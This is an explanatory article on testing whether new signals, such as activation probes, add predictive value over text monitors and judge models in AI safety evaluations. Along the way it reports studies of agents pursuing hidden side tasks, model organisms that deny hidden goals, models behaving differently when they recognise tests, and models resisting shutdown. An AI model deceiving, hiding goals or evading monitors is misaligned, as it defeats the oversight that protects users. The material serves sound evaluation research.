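# Testing whether a new signal adds predictive value to AI safety evaluations

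## What it means for a signal to add predictive value

Incremental validity is how much a new measure improves prediction beyond the information already available. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers use it to decide whether a new questionnaire, interview or ability test is worth giving. AI safety now has the same problem. Developers and outside auditors score models for signs of bad behavior in many ways, such as tests before release or ratings from other models, and they want these scores to predict what a model will do in use. The scores often predict it poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a gap between pre-release test results and real-world behavior, and mentions error-prone models that had benchmark scores similar to those of more reliable models.

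Suppose a lab runs an AI agent that writes code, and a second language model, the judge, rates every transcript of the agent's work for signs of misbehavior. The judge is a text monitor, a classifier or language model that judges another model from its visible text alone. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used the language model Kimi K3 this way to give each step of an agent's work a suspicion score from 0 to 100, without access to the agent's reasoning. Now a research team offers the lab a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. The simplest kind is a logistic regression on the activations at one layer and one token. The team shows that its probe gives higher scores to transcripts with misbehavior than to transcripts without. The lab has to decide whether to install the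 probe.

The case is realistic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) surveys research on monitoring systems in which a probe does the first check, before a language model that uses more compute.

### Three questions about a new signal

The probe reading and the judge's rating are both signals, scores meant to predict a model's behavior. The outcome is the behavior the lab wants to predict, as eventually measured. The judge's rating is also the baseline, the information the lab already has or could get more easily. A new signal must improve on this baseline. The lab can then ask three questions about the probe.

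1. Does it predict the outcome better than chance?
2. Does it predict the outcome better than the baseline does?
3. Do the baseline and the probe together predict the outcome better than the baseline alone?

Only a yes to the last question shows incremental validity. The research team's evidence answers only the question about chance.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain misbehavior, and human reviewers have time to read 40. They can pick the 40 at random, or take those with the highest scores from the judge, one of two probes, or a blend.

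| How reviewers pick the 40 transcripts | Bad transcripts found, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| At random | about 1 |
| Judge alone | 14 |
| Probe A alone | 13 |
| Probe B alone | 12 |
| Judge blended with probe A | 14 |
| Judge blended with probe B | 17 |

Both probes do far better than chance but worse than the judge. Probe A performs better than Probe B on its own, but it is useless to this lab because the judge already finds all 13 transcripts that Probe A finds. Probe B finds four that the judge misses, and the blend finds three of those. Probe B is therefore the better choice for this lab, even though ranking the probes by individual performance would favor Probe A.

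Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report a real example in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The outcome they wanted to detect was whether an attacker had got a model to give harmful answers about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They compared a probe with a text classifier fine-tuned from the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested both on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. Alone, the probe did slightly worse than the text classifier, but a weighted average of the two let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. Pairing the text classifier with a second, smaller text classifier brought only a modest gain, although all three had learned from similar training data. The probe probably added more because its scores correlated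 less with the text classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the same data they used for testing, which makes the weighted average look better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well, so the effect is probably slight.

A signal that beats the baseline will also add to it if the lab combines the two well. A good combination can put all its weight on the better signal, so it is at least as accurate as that signal. With few cases to learn the weights from, though, a lab may combine them badly. Once a new signal beats the old one, the more useful question is often whether the old one still adds anything. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with text monitors as rivals, and in most of their comparisons the best probe won at a fraction of the cost. A lab that accepted this result would make the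 probe its baseline and test whether adding the text monitor improved on it.

A signal with no relation to the outcome can occasionally improve a baseline. For example, if a judge gives long transcripts higher suspicion scores regardless of their content, transcript length can be used to correct those scores. This works even when long transcripts are no more likely to contain misbehavior than short ones. Statisticians call such a signal a suppressor. Suppressors are uncommon in practice, but they are a reason not to reject a candidate signal merely because it predicts nothing alone.

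### The vocabulary of prediction

The standard way to find out whether a test predicts an outcome is to give people the test, measure the outcome independently in the same people, and compute the correlation. Psychologists call the outcome measure the criterion. This method is older than the idea of incremental validity, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes it as already familiar. The behavior in the test need not matter in itself. In the paper's example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about.

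A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together, and a test's validity is usually reported as its correlation with the outcome. *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) gives an example from Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of hiring research. General mental ability tests correlated .51 with later job performance. Adding work samples, in which an applicant does part of the actual job, raised the combined correlation to .63. The increase of .12 is the incremental validity of work samples over ability tests, however well work samples predict performance on their own.

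Cronbach and Meehl distinguish predictive studies from concurrent ones by their timing. In a predictive study, the outcome comes some time after the test. For example, a lab scores a model before release and counts incidents over the following three months. In a concurrent study, the investigator measures both at essentially the same time. For example, a lab compares a probe's reading on a transcript with a human investigator's verdict on that transcript. A signal can do well in a concurrent study and badly in a predictive one, because recognizing misbehavior that is already under way is a different task from forecasting it. Hollinsworth and colleagues' comparison of probes and monitors is concurrent, because they scored each step of an agent's work and checked the scores against labels for the same steps.

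Misbehavior is often a yes-or-no outcome, and for these AI researchers tend to report the AUC (or AUROC) instead of a correlation. The AUC is the chance that a signal scores a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC of 0.98 means that the signal ranks 98 of every 100 such pairs correctly. To act on a signal, however, a lab has to choose a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the signal flags, then matters too, and it can be high. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged between 29% and 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful.

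The two measures can lead to very different conclusions about the same comparison. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their detectors on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks in which some agents pursue a hidden side task alongside the assigned one. Their strongest probe had an AUC of 98.7%, only one percentage point above the strongest text monitor's 97.7%. The gap was much larger when thresholds were set to give a 1% false positive rate and the agent was the large open model Qwen3.5-397B. Of the steps taken after the agent turned to its side task, the best probe flagged at least 25 percentage points more than the Kimi K3 monitor did. The AUC averages over every possible threshold, including thresholds too lax for any lab to use.

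The share of alarms that are real also depends on the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in the population of interest. If one transcript in 1,000 contains misbehavior, the base rate is 0.1%. At that rate, a monitor that catches 90% of bad transcripts with a false positive rate of 1% would flag 90 of the 100 bad transcripts in a set of 100,000, along with 999 harmless ones, so about one alarm in twelve would be real. At a base rate of 10%, about ten in eleven would be real. Hunsley and Meyer cite two warnings about this from psychology textbooks. Wiggins cautioned in 1973 that an increment found at one base rate may not hold at a very different one. Anastasi cautioned in 1988 that even a valid test is likely to add extremely little when the event is very rare or very common.

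Serious misbehavior is rare in ordinary use, so researchers often test detection methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known bad behavior. Hollinsworth and colleagues built one that steers questions about computer chips toward a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, when its instructions mark the user as a business customer, and that denies doing so when asked. Researchers can also use model organisms to isolate what a probe might contribute. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two that deny having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. The transcripts have the same structure, so a monitor that reads only the text cannot tell them apart, yet a probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUC of 99.5%. This is good evidence that activations can hold information that the text lacks, but much weaker evidence about how often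 that happens with ordinary models, since the researchers chose both the behavior and how often it occurred.

### Where the requirement comes from

Psychologists encountered this problem before they had a name for it. In the late 1940s, about 75 psychologists at the University of Michigan evaluated graduate students from 40 clinical psychology programs, and Kelly and Fiske compared the evaluations with how the students later performed. They concluded in 1950, in a passage quoted by the Personality Project, that the most efficient predictions used only the credentials file and objective test profiles, although the staff had collected much more information.

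According to Hunsley and Meyer, the requirement took shape over the next decade or so. A body of work that includes Cronbach and Gleser's *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1957) proposed that a new test for personnel decisions should add to the predictions an employer could already make with the best available methods. Writing about clinical work in 1959, Meehl also asked whether better predictions lead to anything that helps the person assessed, such as more effective treatment. A test could improve predictions without helping that person, just as a probe could improve a lab's forecasts of misbehavior without changing what the lab releases, blocks or repairs.

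Sechrest named the requirement "incremental validity" in 1963. He said a test meant for applied use must at least improve on a brief case history, simple biographical data and a brief interview, which clinicians collect anyway. He also wanted it to improve on simpler and cheaper tests. This standard is much harder to meet than beating chance, because many tests correlate with an outcome by picking up something that a five-minute conversation would also reveal. Psychologists were slow to apply the standard, and the first systematic review of clinical studies that did, by Garb, appeared only in 1984.

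### Three kinds of study

Hunsley and Meyer sort the research that followed into three overlapping kinds, and AI researchers can run a version of each.

In the most common test, the researcher predicts the outcome from the baseline, adds the new score to the equation, and measures how much the prediction improves. The test is strict because the baseline goes in first, so any predictive value the two share is credited to the baseline. Watkins and Glutting used this test in 2000 to see how well a children's intelligence test predicted achievement in reading and mathematics. They began with each child's average across the subtests, then added how widely the subtest scores scattered, then the shape of the profile. Only the shape improved the prediction significantly. Cunningham and colleagues' weighted average of a probe and a text classifier is similar to this design.

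In a different design, the researcher gives the new score to a person who must reach a verdict, and compares verdicts made with and without it. In a 1981 study by Schwartz and Wiedel, six hospital residents in neurology or psychiatry suggested diagnoses for thirteen patients from case histories, physical examinations and medical tests. In half of the cases they also received the patient's results on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, with a computer-generated interpretation. Their diagnoses were significantly more accurate when they had the MMPI, though six residents and thirteen patients are weak evidence for any general claim. In the AI version, the judge model or a human auditor receives the probe's reading. The result can differ from the equation's, because an auditor may ignore a useful number or rely too heavily on a weak one. The researcher can also run a proper experiment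 by deciding at random who gets the extra information. Hunsley and Meyer found few recent studies of this kind.

The remaining design tests a new measure against older measures of the same thing. Hunsley and Meyer consider it especially important when someone adds a scale to a questionnaire that already has many, since people could otherwise make new scales endlessly by rearranging old items. In 1996, Lilienfeld compared a newer MMPI scale for antisocial traits with a long-established one, using several measures of psychopathy and antisocial behavior among students as outcomes. The newer scale added predictive value to the older one for most of the outcomes, and the older added to the newer for several. He concluded that the two measured different facets of psychopathy, which he would have missed if he had asked only which scale was better.

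In 1999, Goldberg applied the same standard to commercial personality tests by comparing them with their free counterparts. His early results showed no clear advantage in validity for the commercial tests. Hunsley and Meyer point out that buyers may still have other reasons to pay for them, such as scoring tools and reference data from large samples. An AI developer could similarly test whether a new deception benchmark or probe design predicts better than last year's version.

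## Choosing the outcome to predict and collecting it

All three kinds of study need a record of the outcome, and in AI safety a good record is hard to get. An employer can look up a salesperson's sales figures a year after hiring, but a lab that wants to predict deception needs a person or another model to read the AI's work and decide what counts as deception. Psychologists call this difficulty the criterion problem. Hunsley and Meyer thought in 2003 that clinical psychologists had made little progress on it since the 1970s.

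### Four outcomes a lab could use

The most direct outcome is how often a released model misbehaves with its users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured this for four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5 graders labeled final replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use.

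Rates like these describe ordinary use better than a staged test can, but they don't cover all of it. The sample left out enterprise accounts, the coding agent Codex, traffic from other companies' software, and any conversation with a file attached, so it would not include an agent destroying a company's database. Very rare failures would probably be missing too, since one that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in one million. The rates also changed over time, and for many categories they varied more within a single release than between one release and the next, although changes to the system prompt during a release may explain part of this.

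Reported incidents are closer to what a lab wants to prevent because they involve actual harm. But an incident enters the record only if somebody notices it, traces it to the AI and reports it. Popular models get more reports because more people use them, and successful deception may never be reported. Incidents are therefore useful for checking whether a signal would have caught known serious cases, but poor for estimating rates.

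Staged tests take few resources, can be repeated, and let a lab study behavior too dangerous to wait for in deployment. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used two as safety outcomes for about 20 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?*: whether a model blackmails or leaks information in fictional scenarios, and whether it resists "jailbreak" prompts written to get around its refusals. They warn that neither estimates harm in deployment. Scoring details also matter a lot. With a single jailbreak prompt, 11 of 22 models refused every request, which left no differences among those 11 to predict. Averaging over three prompts fixed this. On AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks they were evaluating, an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails counts as safe. The safest of 18 models by this measure was the small Llama 3.1 8B, and its score doesn't show whether it refused the tasks or tried and failed.

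*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that scores on five benchmarks depended on the measurement procedure as well as the model. Even a stable score may not be proportional to harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, points out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. Models can also recognize some staged tests as tests and behave differently.

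Researchers who use model organisms know the right answer because they planted the behavior, which removes most arguments about labels. But in planting it, they also set, perhaps unintentionally, how easy the behavior is to find.

### What model organisms can stand for

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied how the way a model organism is made affects attempts to audit it. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. Of 603 versions, 163 met the thresholds for showing their bias often when the patient had the relevant feature and rarely when the patient did not.

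Another language model then audited each of the 163 organisms. In the black-box version of the audit, it could question the organism and read its replies but not inspect its internals. It described the bias it thought it had found, and a judge model scored the description from 1 to 5 against the truth.

The training had covered only the organisms' answers, not their written reasoning. Some cited the patient's race as a reason for a low dose, while others picked the aggressive treatment without mentioning age. Wang, Bau and Wallace measured each organism's verbalization rate, the share of its biased answers in which the written reasoning explicitly used the bias. This rate had a rank correlation of 0.79 with black-box audit success, so the two measures ranked the organisms similarly.

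Whether a model organism mentions its bias affects incremental validity because it changes how much a new signal can add to the baseline. A text monitor can catch nearly every case when the organism announces its bias, leaving little for a probe to add, but the same probe may look indispensable if the organism never mentions it. The researcher's choice of organisms therefore largely determines the result. *AuditBench* (2026) makes the related point that models which freely confess are trivial to detect and poor stand-ins for concealed misalignment.

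However, the correlation of 0.79 is weaker evidence than a sample of 163 organisms would normally provide. Average verbalization rates were 0.79 for the race bias, 0.44 for gender and 0.09 for age, and audits succeeded most often on race and least often on age. Differences among the three biases could produce the whole correlation. If the three groups did not overlap on either measure, the pooled rank correlation would be 0.88 even with no relationship between verbalization and audit success within each group. A measure unrelated to audit success would put three biases in the right order one time in six. The result is plausible, since an auditor who reads the reasoning should benefit when it states the bias openly, but it needs to be repeated with many more behaviors.

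Training can also damage organisms in ways that affect detection. Wang, Bau and Wallace examined 80 organisms from an earlier project, Pando, each trained to follow a hidden rule about which cars to buy. A judge model could tell their reasoning on math problems from the original model's about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Retraining with a gentler method lowered this to about 55%. The organisms that regained the most in general ability were also the ones whose hidden rules became easier to recover with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activations into words.

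There is no simple correction. Among the medical organisms, those with the race bias revealed more through a similar tool when they had kept more of their medical accuracy, but those with the gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their chat ability. A study that uses organisms as outcomes should at least report their verbalization rates and general abilities next to the results, and should include many behaviors.

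### When signal and outcome share a source

If teachers rate their pupils' intelligence after seeing the pupils' scores on an intelligence test, the test will look better than it is when validated against those ratings. Psychologists call this criterion contamination. Hunsley and Meyer describe a wider version, in which the signal and the outcome draw on the same source. For example, if a diagnosis is based on interviews with parents, a questionnaire filled in by parents has an unfair advantage over one filled in by teachers. It is then harder to show that the teachers' questionnaire has incremental validity, however much the teachers know.

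Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) measured the effect directly in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*. Each of 110 participants gave two interviews, one about their life history and one that went through the diagnostic criteria for depression. Interviewers scored symptoms from the diagnostic interview. Language models then predicted that score from a transcript of one interview or the other.

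| What GPT-4 Turbo read | Correlation with the diagnostic interview score | Correlation with a separate depression questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic interview ("mirror") | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Life history interview | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The diagnostic transcript lost its large advantage when the outcome came from the questionnaire instead of the interview. A model reading answers to general questions about work, sleep and relationships did about as well as one reading answers to the diagnostic questions, and two other language models showed much the same pattern. The sample was small and came from one university, and the interview score itself correlated only 0.58 with the questionnaire, which limited how large an advantage could appear. Li, Hussain and colleagues conclude that mirror studies measure reliability, meaning whether a second rater agrees with the first about the same material.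 Such studies do not show that the model can recognize depression from other material.

In AI evaluations, this problem arises when one judge model scores both the signal and the outcome. For example, a judge might rate a model's test transcripts before release and later label its real conversations. It may score blunt answers too low or miss deception in polite ones. If such biases account for 30% of the variation in each set of scores, the two sets will correlate at 0.30 even when the behaviors being measured are unrelated. A probe doesn't share the judge's biases, so its correlation with the outcome isn't inflated in this way, and it will look worse than it should by comparison.

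Switching to a judge from another company helps only partly, because the new judge can still share the evaluated model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judge models overrated models weaker than themselves, often most of all those from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges of different kinds and from different vendors made correlated errors and agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. Agreement between a judge and the model it evaluates is therefore not necessarily independent verification, as *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also cautions.

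The best protection is an outcome that no judge has to interpret, such as a log showing that an agent deleted a file. Where the outcome needs judgment, people who have not seen the signal can label at least a sample. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) advises against using the same models to create and to validate reference labels. Regrading with a different judge is a weaker check but still worthwhile. Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between scores on AgentHarm and on their jailbreak test, both graded by OpenAI models, after adjusting for the tested models' general knowledge. When they replaced the AgentHarm score with refusal rates judged by Google's Gemini, the correlation fell only to 0.67, so a quirk of OpenAI's graders probably explains little of it.

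Using the same grader for the prediction and the outcome can be legitimate when the aim is to predict the grader's own output. Williams and colleagues used the same graders for their pre-release simulations and for real traffic, so an error that inflates both rates equally cancels out when the rates are compared. A close match would show that the simulations reproduce the graders' results on real traffic. Human labels would still be needed to check whether the graders are accurate.

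### How label errors hide a signal's value

Shared errors make a signal look too good. Random errors in the outcome have the opposite effect, and psychologists have long had a formula for the size of it:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of signal × reliability of outcome)

Reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same thing. A lab will have to use the signal with whatever noise it has, so the outcome's reliability is usually the one of interest. If that reliability is 0.64, a signal that would correlate 0.50 with perfect labels will correlate only 0.40 with these, because the correlation is multiplied by the square root of the reliability, 0.80. Averaging three independent labels for each case would raise the reliability to 0.84 and the observed correlation to about 0.46. These gains depend on the labels being independent. Averaging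 three judge models won't remove a blind spot they all share, and running one judge three times can give high reliability even if its labels are inaccurate.

When an outcome is rare, even a small error rate in the labels can make a good signal look nearly useless. Suppose a lab takes its labels from the monitor in the earlier base-rate example. Of 100,000 transcripts, that monitor flags 1,089, of which only 90 are bad, and it misses another 10 bad ones. Against these labels, a perfect signal that identifies exactly the 100 bad transcripts would have an AUC of about 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. For rare behavior, someone has to confirm the positive labels before they are used to judge a signal.

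Some behaviors are easier to label than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six models as judges on about 350 safety prompts in six languages, and found them less reliable on subjective criteria and nuanced kinds of harm. Human raters also struggle to agree on safety concepts, according to safety benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), though there were only five interviews. A narrow outcome such as "told the user it ran a search when it had not" will usually give cleaner labels than "was deceptive", but it covers less.

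Some questions have no correct label, such as how much a household should be willing to pay for cleaner rivers. For these, Alexander and Kling (2026) suggest in *Validity Without Ground Truth* checking whether a model's answers are coherent, for example whether its support for a policy falls as the cost rises. They acknowledge that coherent answers can still be wrong, so a coherence test cannot replace an outcome.

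### Collecting the data

Before anyone looks at the outcomes, the team should fix every part of the signal, including the judge's prompt and version, the probe's layer, the threshold, and the statistic that will summarize the result. Otherwise it is too easy to pick a version that happens to work. Wang, Han and colleagues compared R-Judge, a benchmark in which models classify transcripts as safe or unsafe, with behavior in their blackmail and leaking scenarios. Across the same 18 models, and after the same adjustment for general knowledge, the correlation was +0.41 when R-Judge's score was the share of safe transcripts a model recognized and −0.46 when it was the share of unsafe ones. A team that chose the score after seeing these results could therefore report either a positive or a negative correlation. The team should also define the outcome in advance, which is why Williams and colleagues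 froze their grading instructions before release.

The next step is to split the data into one set for building the signal and another for testing it. A random split of transcripts is rarely good enough, because near-copies end up in both sets. Training on earlier weeks and testing on later ones is closer to how a lab will use the signal, since users, tools and system prompts all change over time. A lab that wants the signal to work on its next model should also hold out whole models for testing. Related organisms should stay in the same set. Of the 163 medical organisms, 58 were blends of another trained version with the original model, and a random split could put a blend in the test set and its parent in the training set. Holding out every organism with a particular bias would be better still.

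The decision that the signal will inform determines what to count as one case.

| Decision | One case | What makes cases independent |
|---|---|---|
| Block this reply? | A response | Different conversations, preferably different users |
| Send this conversation to a reviewer? | A conversation | Different users |
| Which model should a customer choose? | A model | Different model families or developers |
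| Release this version? | A release | Different releases, preferably not close successors |

Confusing these levels is probably the easiest way to overstate the evidence. Thousands of responses from four models may provide a lot of information about those four, but a test of whether a signal can rank models still has a sample size of four. A useless signal would put four models in the correct order by chance one time in 24.

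The same clustering affects estimates of an average misbehavior rate. To correct for it, statisticians divide the number of responses by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of responses per model and the ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the share of variation that lies between models. With 1,000 responses from each of four models and an ICC of only 0.05, the 4,000 responses carry about as much information about models in general as 79 independent ones. The same correction applies to the 1.3 million conversations that Williams and colleagues analyzed, which come from four releases, all in one series.

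Wang, Han and colleagues saw a correlation disappear when they tested more models. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between recognizing safe transcripts on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 18 models were also not fully independent, since they came from only eight developers. Leaving out one developer gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on which one was left out.

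Once the system is running, reviewers will want to read only the cases that the existing monitor flags, but doing so creates verification bias. In the earlier example, the monitor flags 1,089 transcripts, and reviewers who read all of them find 90 bad ones. They don't read the rest, so they record no misses, and the monitor appears to catch everything. Suppose a new probe would find the 10 bad transcripts that the monitor missed. The records count those 10 as harmless, so the probe's most valuable alarms would be counted as false alarms, and a test of incremental validity would miss what the probe adds.

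The remedy is to review a random sample of unflagged cases too, but a small sample will probably miss rare behavior. In the example, a random 1,000 of the 98,911 unflagged transcripts would have about a 10% chance of including even one of the 10 misses. (The decision rule should cover what a lab may conclude from finding none.) A more efficient approach is to review, for example, the 500 unflagged transcripts that the probe scores highest and a random 1,000 of the rest, with each random transcript weighted to represent about 98. If a lab is comparing several new signals, it should use each one to select some of the transcripts, and reviewers should not know which signal was used to select which transcript.

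Outcomes are harder to collect for blocked outputs. If a monitor stops an agent from running a command, no one learns whether the command would have done damage. Recording such cases as harmless penalizes signals that correctly predicted trouble, and dropping them removes many of the clearest cases and narrows the range of scores. One option is to change the outcome from damage done to damage attempted and have reviewers judge the blocked command. Another is to let the agent continue in a sandbox with simulated tools. Williams and colleagues did this to study how an unreleased model would behave, without giving it access to live systems. Evaluators can also start by recording a new signal's scores without using them to block anything, although existing safeguards will still block some outputs.

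Where none of this is possible, a lab can at least find out how much the missing cases matter. In Wang, Han and colleagues' study, some models gave unusable answers on a benchmark called InjecAgent, and only 39% of one model's answers were valid. The researchers recalculated the scores twice, counting every unusable answer first as safe and then as a failure. A lab can do the same with blocked outputs. If the new signal improves on the baseline under both assumptions, the blocked cases probably don't matter much to the conclusion. If it improves under only one, the lab needs to learn more about what it has been blocking.

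## Choosing the baseline the signal must improve on

A lab can make almost any signal look useful by comparing it with a weak enough baseline. The table lists seven candidate baselines, roughly in order of the resources they require, and the claim that improving on each would support.

| Baseline | What it takes | What a gain over it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | A count of past cases | The signal carries some information about the outcome |
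| Previous release's rate | Monitoring data from the last release | The signal detects how the new release differs |
| General capability score | Published benchmark results | The signal reflects more than how capable a model is |
| Keyword or small text classifier | Some labeled examples | The signal picks up more than topic and wording |
| The model's own answer | One extra question | The signal reveals something the model does not report |
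| Prompted judge model | A call to a large model for each transcript | The signal catches what a good reader of the transcript misses |
| Full existing test suite | Everything the lab already runs | The signal adds to the lab's current practice |

The choice of baseline depends on the decision. A capability score and the previous release's rate are each the same for every conversation with a given model, so they can help a lab compare models but not decide which conversations to review. Text classifiers and judges can help with both, because they score individual transcripts and a lab can average those scores for each model.

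A baseline that takes more effort to produce is not always harder to beat. Williams and colleagues' simulations forecast GPT-5.4's misbehavior better than OpenAI's existing tests did, but no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous release. A lab should therefore compare its signal with simple baselines even after the signal has beaten a more elaborate one.

### What each baseline tests

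The base rate is worth including as a baseline because some scores on published benchmarks fall below what it would give. Wang, Han and colleagues examined R-Judge's main score, F1, which combines the share of unsafe transcripts a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Because 52.7% of R-Judge's transcripts are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would get an F1 of 0.690. Five of 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe transcripts from unsafe ones to some extent. Averaging the accuracy on safe transcripts with the accuracy on unsafe ones avoids this problem, because always answering "unsafe" then scores only 0.5.

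A small text classifier is a more demanding check on a probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studies whether probes can predict how a model will respond to a question, such as whether it will refuse or answer wrongly. One baseline always predicts the more common response, and another uses only the words and word pairs in the question. The paper defines what a probe adds as its accuracy minus that of the strongest baseline. A probe can score poorly on this measure and still add predictive value to the baseline, like Probe B in the first example. A gain over word counts does not prove that the information exists only in the activations, because a more capable model might find it in the text. Comparing the probe with a judge model would help settle this.

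A lab should ask the model directly before building a probe, because asking is easy and a probe that finds only what the model readily admits adds little. However, what models say and what they do can differ. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, point out that a model may endorse human oversight in principle and still resist being shut down. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, notes several in which agents recognized an action as unsafe and took it anyway.

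Improving on the full test suite supports the strongest claim, but a lab has to combine the suite's scores first, and a simple average can discard information. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) gives an example with three refusal benchmarks. Strict models do well on two of them and badly on the third, which penalizes refusing harmless requests, so averaging the three cancels part of what they share. With the third score reversed, 25 well-chosen questions reproduced the combined ranking of models with a correlation of 0.96. A new signal might appear to add predictive value to a badly averaged suite only because it restores information that the average discarded.

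A single benchmark is not an adequate baseline in place of the full suite. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. A signal that adds predictive value to one refusal benchmark may therefore add none when the baseline includes three.

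### Making the comparison fair

Researchers have more incentive to tune their own signal than the baseline, so equal tuning effort has to be a rule. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared probes with language models prompted to judge whether a conversation was high-stakes, and tried several prompt templates for each model. Some models refused to answer, so the researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to two prewritten verdicts. Without this step, the probes could have outperformed the models partly because of the refusals.

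The signal needs limits on tuning too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) chose the layer for each of ten probes on separate data, then kept it fixed for every test.

A baseline's design can matter as much as its tuning. Some probes use features from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which such probes used a whole text and appeared to outperform ordinary probes. The advantage shrank when the researchers let the ordinary probes use the whole text too.

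The baseline should also learn from the same data as the new signal. If a probe trains on 10,000 labeled transcripts and the judge gets only a prompt, the probe's gain may come from the labels. The high-stakes study addressed this by also fine-tuning language models as text classifiers on its training set. The shared data can include past outcomes as well. OpenAI's existing tests use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, so their failure rates are not forecasts of ordinary use. Williams and colleagues converted them into forecasts by fitting a line for each kind of misbehavior, relating test results to real rates in earlier GPT-5 releases. That was fairer than using the raw rates, but each line was fitted to at most three earlier releases, so the baseline may still have been weaker than it needed to be.

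A monitor with a lower detection rate can catch more bad transcripts on the same budget if it is cheaper to run. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts are bad. A judge that catches 90% of the bad transcripts it reads would find 90 if it read everything, but only about one if the budget covers one transcript in 100. A probe that catches 60% but is cheap enough to run on every transcript would find 60. Comparing the two at equal cost shows which one the lab should buy, while running both on every transcript shows which one holds more information. Researchers should state which comparison they made.

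The baseline should contain only information that the lab would have when it makes the decision. For example, a forecast made before release can't use incident reports from after release. The available information also depends on who is deciding, since outside auditors usually can't see a model's full written reasoning. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used public conversations to estimate how often OpenAI's models misbehave in real use. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge increased the average error of these estimates from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, and roughly tripled the error for one category, concealed uncertainty. A probe for concealed uncertainty might therefore add a lot of predictive value for an outside auditor who has access to activations but not to the reasoning, and much less for the developer.

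### General capability

More capable models often do better on safety tests, sometimes because they understand the questions better. Research on this usually starts from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024). *Safetywashing* collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put every benchmark on the same scale. It then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that captured the most variation among models. This sum, which accounted for 71% of the variation, was each model's capability score. Finally, the study computed the rank correlation between this score and the score on each safety benchmark, with each safety benchmark oriented so that higher meant safer.

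| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
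| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated 0.68 with each other on average. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could use such benchmarks to present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, which they called safetywashing. They recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

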